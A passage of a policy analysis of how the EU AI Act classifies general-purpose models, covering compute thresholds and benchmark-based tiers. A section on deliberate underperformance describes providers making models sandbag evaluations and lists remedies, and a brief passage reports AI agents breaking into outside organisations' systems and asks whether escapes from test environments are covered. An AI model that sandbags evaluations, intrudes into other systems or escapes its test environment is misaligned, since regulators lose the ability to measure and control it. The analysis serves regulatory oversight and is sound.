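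But a model can produce words without being able to reason with them. Whisper generates text but cannot answer a question about what it has transcribed. The condition works because most large models that produce language were trained to predict a huge variety of text, and that variety makes them general. The Commission comes close to admitting this when it gives a "broad range of natural language" in the training data as further evidence of generality, but it did not make the training data part of the criterion.

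Recital 99 of the AI Act lists text, audio, images and video together as flexible forms of content, without giving language priority. The European Commission accepts in its questions and answers that a model limited to one of these can be general if that type of content is "flexible enough". It includes image generators for the same reason, because they can produce "a wide range of visual outputs".

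The Commission does not apply that reasoning to music. A music generator can produce film scores, dance tracks and advertising jingles, much as an image generator can produce portraits, posters and product designs. If different pictures are different tasks, different pieces of music should be too. Pictures probably do serve more purposes than music, since they include diagrams, maps and page layouts, but the Commission does not make this argument. The exclusion matters to musicians because, although EU copyright law still protects their work, the provider of an excluded music model need not publish a summary of the model's training data.

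Recent video models are a stronger challenge to the claim about language. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that the video generator Veo 3 could outline objects, detect edges, edit images and solve simple mazes without being trained specifically for those tasks. They gave it a starting image and an instruction for each problem, then read the answer from the video. Its results were uneven, and video is poorly suited to tasks such as giving a legal opinion. Still, the model performed distinct tasks, rather than the same task on different subjects. The criterion already covers Veo 3 if its training compute is high enough, because the model generates video from text. The criterion would not cover a model that learned similar skills from video alone and took no text input.

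Test scores do not yet solve this problem. MMLU only works on models that answer questions in text, so ESM3, GraphCast and Movie Gen have no score. Counting a missing score as zero would make every such model look narrow, whatever it could do in its own field. In April 2025 the AI Office judged benchmarks too immature to classify models, and the final guidelines say only that the Commission may take them into account later. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring breadth directly, through the mental abilities that different tasks demand.

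## The upper line: 10^25 FLOP, and the case for moving it to 10^26

The upper line, at 10^25 FLOP, applies only to models that already count as general-purpose and concerns their capability, whereas the lower line concerns breadth.

Article 51 of the AI Act puts a model in the upper class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any GPAI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, according to the text reproduced by ai-act-law.eu.

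The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission if its model meets the compute threshold or has high-impact capabilities, so a model below the threshold can still require notification. But its provider would have to judge for itself whether the model matches the most advanced ones, so compute will probably prompt most notifications.

### Notice before training ends

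Article 52(1) gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the period can start early because developers plan training carefully and allocate computing resources in advance.

The notification deadline can move by weeks depending on when the two-week period starts. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100 chips would take about 87 days to complete a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and would cross the 10^25 line on day 29. The provider would have until day 43 to notify if the two weeks ran from the crossing, but only until around the start of training if they ran from when it committed the chips.

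The Act does not specify when a provider "knows". Erben and colleagues, in the JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds*, identify six possible moments.

| Stage | Usual timing | What the provider knows about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | The most compute it could use |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | A rough estimate from model size and data |
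| Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | A better estimate, though the method may change |
| Committing resources | Days to 2 weeks before | A high-confidence estimate |
| Starting training | Day 0 | First measurements |
| Finishing training | Usually 2 to 6 months after the start | The final figure |

The study favours the moment when the provider commits its resources, because the estimate is then reliable and most of the money is still unspent. But its summary recommends an initial notice three to four weeks before training, which is earlier than the table allows. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should estimate compute before the main pre-training run begins, which is consistent with either timing.

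An early notice contains little information about danger because there is no trained model to examine yet. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest follow-up notices when training ends and when the model is final. They also expect difficulty with developers that update a model continuously and never commit to a single training run. Such a provider could notify the Commission when it adopts a training plan that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

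If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model once it learns of it.

### Rebuttal, and designation below the line

When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, as Orrick explains. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects the model's achieved or expected capabilities. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model counts as upper class from the moment it met the conditions. A provider that postpones its safety work while waiting for an answer could therefore already be in breach.

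Early notice makes rebuttal harder. Before training, a provider has no test results and can only compare its design with existing models, as Erben and colleagues point out. After training, rebuttal should become easier each year for a model just above the line, because the standard for high-impact capabilities rises with the best models. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 may now be well below that standard. Rebuttal could therefore remove weaker models from the upper class without changing the threshold, but each case would take time for both the company and the Commission.

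The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as upper-class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, data, compute, abilities and users. The annex doesn't weight these criteria, so the Commission has to decide how much a large user base matters when test results are modest. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

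### What changes above the line

Article 55 requires providers in the upper class to evaluate their models with standardised methods, including adversarial testing. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The Commission's July 2026 announcement, reported by Xinhua, listed cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks to address. Open-source providers in this class lose their exemption from the documentation rules.

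No harmonised technical standard yet specifies how to meet these duties. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for GPAI models, according to the European Parliament's research service. Providers can follow the voluntary code of practice instead, but only a harmonised standard would create a legal presumption that they comply.

The line may also matter for models that a company never releases to the public. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the Act may still cover them. Recital 97 exempts some models used purely for internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But the Act's definition excludes pre-release research models, so a company could have to give notice of a planned training run and still dispute whether the other duties apply before the model reaches the market.

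### From two models to more than thirty

Outside counts of models above 10^25 FLOP rose from two in December 2023 to eight in August 2024. The latest available figure, for May 2026, is more than 30, which a compliance company attributes to Epoch AI in *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026).

The 2026 figure is best treated as a minimum. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models by June 2025, and developers kept training large models after that. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the line in the coming months. Erben and colleagues had forecast from 25 to hundreds of such models by August 2026.

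Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Outside counts of these models rest on estimates, so they cannot replace the list.

### The case for 10^26

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry submission, asked the Commission to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, if possible before the duties began to apply that August. It argues that the existing threshold is too blunt because it covers less capable models than those lawmakers meant to include. It accepts compute as the most practical measure for now, but proposes letting providers classify a model by its tested capabilities.

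The submission also objects to an AI Office proposal that would have added a modification's compute to the original model's. Under that proposal, a small company could take a model just below 10^25 FLOP, make a minor safety improvement and become the provider of a model with systemic risk. Companies might then avoid such improvements. Raising the line to 10^26 would not solve this, since the same thing could happen to a model just below the new line.

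France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported revising the threshold and including a mechanism for rebuttal.

Erben and colleagues make the most detailed argument, and also recommend 10^26 FLOP. They want the upper class to contain the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and expect the current 10^25 line to include older models that probably pose no systemic risk. At 10^26, for example, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B would lose their presumption.

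One recommendation is to review the threshold twice a year, based on the number of models above it, recent gains in ability and improvements in algorithms. Frontier training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so it roughly doubled every six months. At that pace, if the threshold were raised tenfold, the largest training runs would be as far above it after only 17 to 20 months as they had been above the old one.

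An automatic rule could avoid repeated decisions about where to set the line. The study considers setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run, so a record of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would put the line at 5 × 10^25. But developers could not be sure which side of the line a planned model would fall on, and a leading laboratory could move the line by choosing what to disclose. The study's main text leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body instead.

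Frequent changes would also be difficult under EU law. A delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A disputed change could still be pending when the next six-monthly review began.

One argument for 10^26 is that the AI Office has too few staff to oversee the models above the current line. Its AI safety unit had about 40 people in autumn 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). With more than 30 models in the upper class, that is little more than one person per model. But the Act does not require the Office to evaluate every model itself, and several models from one company can share much of the same safety work. The Office could also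 hire more people, and *Regulation 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) added a requirement to give it adequate resources. The staff shortage is therefore a weak reason to release models from their duties, though it is a good reason to decide which ones to inspect first.

### Tracking the frontier or tracking a level of danger

Much of the disagreement comes from two different aims, and Erben and colleagues treat the choice between them as an open question. A regulator may want to learn early about the newest abilities, in which case the line should rise as the largest models use more training compute. Or it may want to cover every model that can do certain dangerous things, however old or ordinary the model has become.

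The second aim is a reason not to raise the line. If a model can help an amateur build a weapon, it will still be dangerous a year later, when better models exist. By then, more companies will be able to offer the same ability, some with less experience of safety work. Hacker took the same view of danger in 2023, objecting that systemic risks already existed at 10^24 FLOP.

Strictly applied, this aim requires a falling threshold, because better algorithms produce the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later. Over the same period, a threshold that followed the frontier at four- to fivefold growth a year would rise to between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27, more than a thousand times higher. A threshold fixed at 10^25 serves neither aim exactly.

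Lowering the line would cover many small developers and older models, so Erben and colleagues would do it only as a last resort. They also argue that society can adapt to an AI ability, for instance by using AI to find and repair the software flaws that other AI could exploit. This is plausible for some cyberattacks, since defenders can install updates, but less convincing for biological weapons, where defence may require new vaccines and years of work.

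The strongest reason for exempting older models applies only when anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, because duties on one more provider may then achieve little. If a few companies offer a dangerous capability only through their own websites, requiring each of them to secure it can still keep it from people who would misuse it.

The Act's wording favours a threshold that tracks the most advanced models. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the thresholds, when necessary, so that they "reflect the state of the art". The Commission similarly describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. On this reading, it has good legal grounds for raising the line. But it would then have to designate dangerous models below the new line one by one. That requires expert staff, and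 the shortage of such staff is an argument for raising the line.

### Neutrality and reach

Raising the threshold would not answer the objection that any single number is a poor way to classify AI. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE, 2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the Act's "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" as a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that the law should treat products that do the same thing alike, whatever technique produced them. If two models have equal abilities but one took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the other 5 × 10^24, the Act presumes high-impact capabilities only in the first.

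Providers can rebut the classification and the Commission can designate smaller models, which reduces this difference but does not remove it. The larger model's provider has to prove that its model is an exception, while the Commission may never contact the smaller model's provider. Moving the line to 10^26 FLOP would leave more capable models below it, where the Commission has to identify them itself.

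A model's reach can be grounds for classifying it, regardless of how the developer trained it. Under Annex XIII, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end users also counts but has no threshold, and neither figure automatically puts a model in the upper class.

The JRC collection that contains the compute study also includes a study of reach, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk*. According to the editors' note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, many of the problems the collection covers still lack a widely accepted solution. Measuring reach is one of the harder problems because people can run a downloaded model without registering anywhere, and a company that builds a popular app on someone else's model may count as one business user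 while serving millions of people.

EU law already regulates services by reach through the Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that law. According to Uuk's summary of her analysis, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface considers the Digital Services Act the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use. But it does not regulate how developers build or train models, so it cannot replace the AI Act's duties. Reach is therefore better used alongside capability than in place of it.

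### The American lines at 10^26

Supporters of a higher EU threshold can cite two US state laws that use 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The federal reporting threshold at the same level no longer applies.

California uses the figure differently. SB 53 makes training compute part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer cannot rebut the classification and the state cannot designate a smaller model. The strictest duties, which include publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also have annual revenue above $500 million. International companies would find an EU line at 10^26 FLOP easier to remember, but they would still face two different sets of duties.

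The revoked order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3 and Evo 2 both exceed it. The EU has no such threshold for specialised models, and raising its general threshold would not create one.

### The rule in December 2026

The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in early December 2026. The Digital Omnibus left Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII unchanged, and no delegated act was known to have changed the figure.

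The Commission had considered the question for more than a year. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) included a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. These priorities favour changing the number over developing alternatives to it. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, as Bertuzzi reported.

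Enforcement has since begun to test other parts of the rules. During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

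Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, since the Act generally exempts testing before release. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not settle this, because the answer depends on when the Act's duties begin.

The incidents do make it politically harder to remove models from the upper class. In November, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to enforce the existing rules fully and to build the capacity to check providers' compute figures. If the Commission still adopted a higher threshold in December 2026, it would take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, unless Parliament and the Council both agreed sooner not to object.

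## From MMLU bands to a weighted set of tests

The AI Act allows the Commission to supplement its compute threshold with benchmarks. The simplest way would be to choose one test, divide its scale into bands and assign each model to a tier by its score. If a regulator in 2023 had set hypothetical cutoffs at 60% and 80% on MMLU, GPT-3 (43.9%) would have landed in the bottom tier, Chinchilla (67.5%) in the middle one and GPT-4 (86.4%) in the top one. Those cutoffs would have sorted the three models sensibly, although The Future Society preferred compute for its own tiers that year.

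Unlike training compute, a test score reflects improvements in data and algorithms, and outsiders can check it without seeing the provider's records. MMLU's test set, with 14,042 questions, is also large enough to give a precise score. For a model that answers 80% correctly, the standard error from the choice of questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 14,042), or about 0.3 percentage points. The errors that made MMLU unsuitable as a basis for tiers are much larger and have other causes.

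### Scores near the ceiling

The best MMLU score rose by more than 42 points between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, but by only about six over the next three years. CodeSOTA (2026), a site that tracks benchmark results, lists 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Precision AI Academy (2026) puts the leading models of May 2026 between 88% and 94%.

Models kept improving during those years, but their MMLU scores barely rose. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *MMLU-Pro* that GPT-4o improved by more than 10% on a mathematics benchmark but by only about one point on MMLU. Most of its rivals in early and mid-2024 scored 86% or 87% on MMLU.

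As MMLU scores converge, bands no longer separate strong models from ordinary ones. A top tier starting at 80% would have included both GPT-4o (88.0%) and OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o mini (81.8%). A regulator could raise the threshold to 90%, but that would leave little room to distinguish between models above it.

### Errors in the answer key

A model that knew every subject perfectly would still not score 100% on MMLU, because some of the official answers are wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Some questions have the wrong option marked as correct, some have two correct options or none, and some leave out information needed to answer them. One econometrics question, for example, refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere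 in the test. Virology had the highest error rate, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions checked.

These errors lower the highest score a model can realistically reach. A model that answered every sound question correctly and matched the answer key on a quarter of the faulty ones would score about 95% (93.5 + 0.25 × 6.5), and GPT-5.2 is already within three points of that. A model that matches the key on much more than a quarter of the faulty questions may have memorised it. Gema and colleagues raise this possibility for professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones.

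Errors can also change which model ranks first. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first when only the sound questions counted. But faulty questions can't explain every change in the researchers' comparison. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%, and removing faulty questions could cause that drop only if more than 80% of the questions were faulty. The earlier scores came from Stanford's HELM project, so different testing methods probably account for part of the change.

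### Leaked questions

MMLU has been online since 2020, and developers train language models on text from the web, so a model may have seen the exam and its answers, a problem researchers call contamination. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2024) reports that some models, given MMLU questions without the answer options, produced options identical to the originals. This suggests they had seen the exam, because even a knowledgeable model has no good way to work out the exact wording of the wrong answers.

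The same researchers built a replacement test from questions on more than 1,000 websites. They reworded the questions, shuffled the options and often replaced one option with "None of the other choices". GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. Contamination accounts for only part of that drop, because the researchers also chose harder questions.

Comparing two models on both tests removes most of the effect of difficulty. Llama 3.3 70B beat the older Llama 3 70B by 4.3 points on MMLU, but the two were nearly equal on the new test, at 68.8% and 68.9%. The newer model's training may have included more material resembling MMLU, or it may have improved at something that only MMLU measures. Either way, a band boundary at 85% on MMLU would have put the two models in different tiers because of a difference that didn't appear on the new test.

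Zhao and colleagues keep 10,000 of their questions secret and publish another 10,000 of similar difficulty. If models start to do better on the public half than on the secret half, the public questions have probably leaked into training data.

Contamination can greatly inflate scores. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on reworded test questions reached GPT-4's level on MMLU and two other benchmarks. A developer could inflate its scores by accident, though to a lesser degree, because searching the training data for exact copies of test questions would miss reworded ones.

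The evidence on newer models is weaker. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8% of them with their answers. They also rewrote 100 questions to describe their key people or things indirectly, and the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. However, GPT-4o scored only 58.8% on the original wording, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2%, barely better than guessing. Some of the chosen subjects are hard, but scores that low suggest a fault in the testing. Reddy M and Karmakar also estimated that contamination adds four points to MMLU scores, but they did not measure this directly. They multiplied accuracy by the share of questions found online and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

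### One model, several scores

Two testers can give the same model the same questions and get different scores. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three widely used testing programs on Meta's LLaMA 65B. The model scored 63.7% with a program that asks it to write the letter of its answer, 63.6% with one that follows MMLU's original procedure and compares the probabilities of the four letters, and 48.8% with one that compares the probabilities of the full text of each option. If the line between two tiers were 60%, the model's tier would have depended on which program the tester used.

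MMLU scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts and found that scores typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and in one case by 11. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ranked 11 models and then made small changes to the questions, such as reordering the options or replacing the letters with unusual symbols. Some models moved by up to eight places.

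Developers can choose the testing method that gives their model the highest score. Google's 90% score for Gemini Ultra came from a method in which the model reasons through each question many times and gives the majority answer if enough attempts agree. Mai and Liang (2024) report in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that it scored 83.7% with the usual five sample questions and a single answer. They retested 25 other models with nearly uniform prompts, and their results differed from the developers' by up to five points. All eight closed models in the group scored lower than their developers had reported. GPT-4 dropped from 86.4% to 82.4%, which would have put it below a threshold of 85%.

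Better tests and fixed procedures can solve much of this. Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro by removing 5,886 easy MMLU questions, adding harder ones from other sources, raising the number of options to as many as ten and having experts check the answers. Changing the prompt typically moved MMLU-Pro scores by only about two points. The gap between GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 Turbo was one point on MMLU and nine on MMLU-Pro. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview later scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro, so a band based on that test would also soon have had too little room below the maximum score to separate stronger models.

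### How the JRC proposal chooses its tests

One response is to combine several tests and replace them when they stop being useful. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose this in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, one of the six outside studies that the JRC published. They turn a model's results into a single score and compare it with the score of a reference model the regulator chooses. The method addresses only high-impact capabilities, the main ground for placing a model in the upper class, and the researchers leave open whether the Commission should use it for legal classification.

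They want tests that researchers and developers already accept, which they would judge by signs such as more than 100 citations. Each test should measure general ability or add a skill that the others miss. It should also be public, so that providers can run it themselves. As a rough guide, a run should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days.

Publishing the tests risks the contamination that damaged MMLU. The researchers would therefore let the regulator keep hidden test sets or offer private tests through an online interface. An expert group could help select the tests.

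| Test | Task | Best score in the study's trial |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in 14 fields | 81.3% |
| GPQA-diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 71.7% |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark | 95.2% |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 97.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 of 500 tasks) | Repairs to real software | Not included |
| MLE-bench (reduced version) | Machine-learning engineering projects | Not included |

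Under the saturation rule, a test is saturated when the three most capable models all score within one percentage point of its natural ceiling, which is 100% for a percentage score. The regulator may lower the ceiling if some of the test's own answers are wrong. MMLU needs this adjustment because its faulty questions put its practical maximum near 95%, so it might otherwise never count as saturated.

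The rule can also retire a test too late. A test separates the best models only if the gaps between their scores are large compared with the measurement error, and those gaps can disappear well below 99%. A regulator could instead retire a test once the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart.

### Turning several scores into one

Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the scores with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising many measurements with a few. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. In each column, the analyst subtracts the average from each score and divides by a measure of their spread, so that easy and hard tests have comparable scales.

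With four tests, each model is a point in a four-dimensional space. The method finds the straight line along which these points spread out most. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so this line runs roughly from models that are weak on all four tests to models that are strong on all four. A model's position along the line is its first principal component, which the researchers interpret as general capability.

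For the four tests in the trial, the calculation reduces to a short formula: enter each score as a fraction, multiply it by the test's weight, add up the four products and subtract 5.25. For GPT-4o, it works as follows:

| Test | Weight | GPT-4o's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.911 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.436 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.095 |
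| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.786 |

The sum is 6.23, and subtracting 5.25 leaves about 0.98. The published figure is slightly higher, at 0.993, because the formula shows rounded weights. An average model in the table scores about zero, and a perfect result on all four tests would give 4.90.

GPQA-diamond has the largest weight mainly because its scores varied least, so each point on it counts for more. After the adjustment for spread, the four tests contribute almost equally, with shares between 23% and 26%. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore also offer a simpler version, which is close to an ordinary average. On their data, an ordinary average puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o as the full formula. The simpler version would be easier to explain to a court or a small company, and seems to lose very little.

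The formula does not determine where the threshold should be. That remains a legal and political choice, as it is with a compute threshold. The researchers used GPT-4o as the reference model for illustration, and wrote that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July 2025.

### The staged filter and the six-monthly update

Running six tests on every model would waste money, so the proposal filters out weak models in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, which have minimum scores of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass take the remaining tests, including the expensive ones, and receive a combined score. All three percentages are illustrative.

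The first stage would have removed 19 of the 33 models in the trial. The second would have removed three more if a model has to reach both minimum scores, as the researchers seem to intend. That would have left 11 models, including all nine at or above GPT-4o, so the filter would have avoided two-thirds of the expensive testing without wrongly excluding any model.

Every six months, the regulator would replace saturated tests, revise the testing instructions and reset the threshold. The new threshold should fall between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest of the rest, so older models would drop out of the class as better ones appeared. This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, but the updates could face the same legal delays as six-monthly changes to the compute threshold.

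The instructions would address the prompting problem. For the question-and-answer tests, the model reasons before it answers and sees no sample questions. Providers run MMLU-Pro once and average three runs on each of the others. For the software tests, they must give the model a command line, a Python tool and a code-editing tool.

### The trial on 33 models

In the trial, the first component explained 69% of the variation in the models' scores, the second 18% and the third 6%. A single number therefore leaves out nearly a third of the variation. For example, a model that is excellent at programming and mediocre at science can get the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

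Hobbhahn and colleagues then checked how much the ranking depended on errors in the test scores, the choice of tests, and the models used to calculate the weights. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the test scores gave a tau of 0.97, and errors of 5 points gave 0.91. Removing any one of the four tests gave between 0.91 and 0.93, which means that about 20 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. With only two tests left, tau was still at least 0.80. Recalculating the weights from three randomly chosen models gave an average of 0.81.

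These results offer limited reassurance because the 33 models range from Llama 2 to o3-mini, and almost any sensible test would put most of them in the right order. A regulator needs accuracy close to the threshold, where Mistral Large scored 0.05 below GPT-4o. An error of two points on GPQA-diamond alone shifts the combined score by 0.065, which is more than that gap, and Epoch AI gives standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points for its own runs of that test.

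Replacing the whole set of tests is also a harsher check than removing one. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the company replaced the tests on its ranking of open models in 2024 because the old ones had become too easy and some newer models showed signs of contamination. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models then moved by as many as 59 places. That ranking covered more models than the JRC trial, so places are not directly comparable, but a six-monthly update might reorder models more than the trial suggests.

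The data also has serious defects, many of which the researchers acknowledge. They call the trial a proof of concept and used only four of the six proposed tests. They estimated missing results from the pattern in the rest of the table, which can make the tests seem to agree more than they do.

DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, came 31st of 33. It kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Its recorded score on GPQA-diamond was 7.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, while Epoch AI measured 71.7% on the same test. Based on the trial's results, the staged filter would have excluded it at the first stage.

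Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that there may be other such cases, and the table contains some likely ones. QwQ-32B-Preview, another model that reasons at length, scored 2.7% on MMLU-Pro but 80.5% on HumanEval. Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, scored 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview, but only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. These rows helped determine the weights, so a regulator would have to collect the data again before using the formula.

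### Deliberate underperformance

A legal threshold changes the incentive to cheat. Developers usually want high scores, and Reiter (2025) accuses large companies of adjusting even well-designed tests such as SWE-bench, or the rules for ranking models on them, to make their own models look better. Epoch AI found some evidence against exaggeration in self-reported results when it reran GPQA-diamond on leading models and saw no significant difference from the developers' figures. That comparison would not detect contamination, which raises the score regardless of who runs the test.

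Inflated scores would push a model into the upper class, so a provider that wants to avoid the extra duties needs a low score. It could train the model to do badly on the tests, which is known as sandbagging, or it could leave the model unchanged and run the tests in a way that lowers its score. DeepSeek-R1's result suggests the second approach could work well, because a token limit that was too low gave a leading model one of the worst scores in the table.

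A provider could get a model that scores just above the threshold below it with very little cheating. Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.108 and would have fallen below GPT-4o if it had lost 3.5 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or about seven of the test's 198 questions. This would be harder with a much stronger model. To get o3-mini below the threshold through GPQA-diamond alone, its provider would have had to reduce its score from 66% to about 2%, which anyone would notice.

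The staged filter makes evasion easier because failing a single test exempts a model. o3-mini's score on MMLU-Pro would have needed to drop only from 79.2% to just under 65%. A regulator could reduce this risk by exempting a model only if it fails two tests, or by checking a random sample of the models the filter removes.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Providers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise or to lower the score.
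- Detailed instructions leave less freedom to run a test badly.
- Statistical analysis and whistleblowers could expose manipulation.
- If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the method the provider claims to have used, the regulator's result counts.

They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers would take a low score as a sign of a poor model. This works only if the provider has to publish the score it gives the regulator. Otherwise, it could advertise a high result from one procedure and submit a low one from another. The regulator's right to repeat the test is the strongest of these remedies, though the regulator would need access to the model and staff to run the test. Detecting a model trained to fail is harder, because it would fail the regulator's test too. Comparing its results on the public questions with those on hidden questions of similar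 difficulty could reveal the training, unless the training had made the model worse at the whole subject, in which case the provider would be selling a weaker product.

### Which tests still separate the leading models

Most of the proposed tests were saturated by 2026. In the trial, o3-mini had already scored 97.0% on HumanEval and 95.2% on MATH-level-5, which left little room for improvement, and the researchers thought HumanEval might be saturated. MMLU-Pro became saturated later, when the best models reached about 90%.

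GPQA-diamond remained useful a little longer. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard the company has since archived, lists the top three scores on 1 September as 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. First and third place are about one and a half questions apart. The saturation rule would still allow the test, because all three scores are more than four points below 100%. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheap model, ranked above the far more expensive Claude Fable 5.1, so the scores are weak evidence of which models are the most advanced.

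SWE-bench Verified separates models somewhat better. In May 2026, Precision AI Academy listed scores of 88.7% for GPT-5.5, 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the proposal uses 50 of the 500 tasks to save money, so each task is worth two points and the standard error at these scores is nearly five points. The reduced version could not separate GPT-5.5 from Claude Opus 4.7, and could not reliably separate either from Gemini 3.1 Pro. MLE-bench may leave more room for higher scores because its projects are longer, but its results also depend more on the tools and time that the tester allows.

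Replacement tests may not last long either. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. Leading models gained 30 points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be especially hard for AI. The models are also becoming more alike. In March 2026, the best models from four companies were within 25 points of one another on a chess-style rating scale based on human votes, so some of the bunching in test scores probably reflects similar abilities and not just saturated tests.

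Even when the old tests are saturated, they can show that a model exceeds a fixed level such as GPT-4o's. A model that scored 90% on MMLU-Pro, 95% on GPQA-diamond and 100% on the other two tests would get 4.48 from the JRC formula, far above GPT-4o's 0.99 and close to the maximum of 4.90. To apply the Act's moving standard, however, the Commission would need tests on which the most advanced models still get many answers wrong.

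## Testing for generality directly

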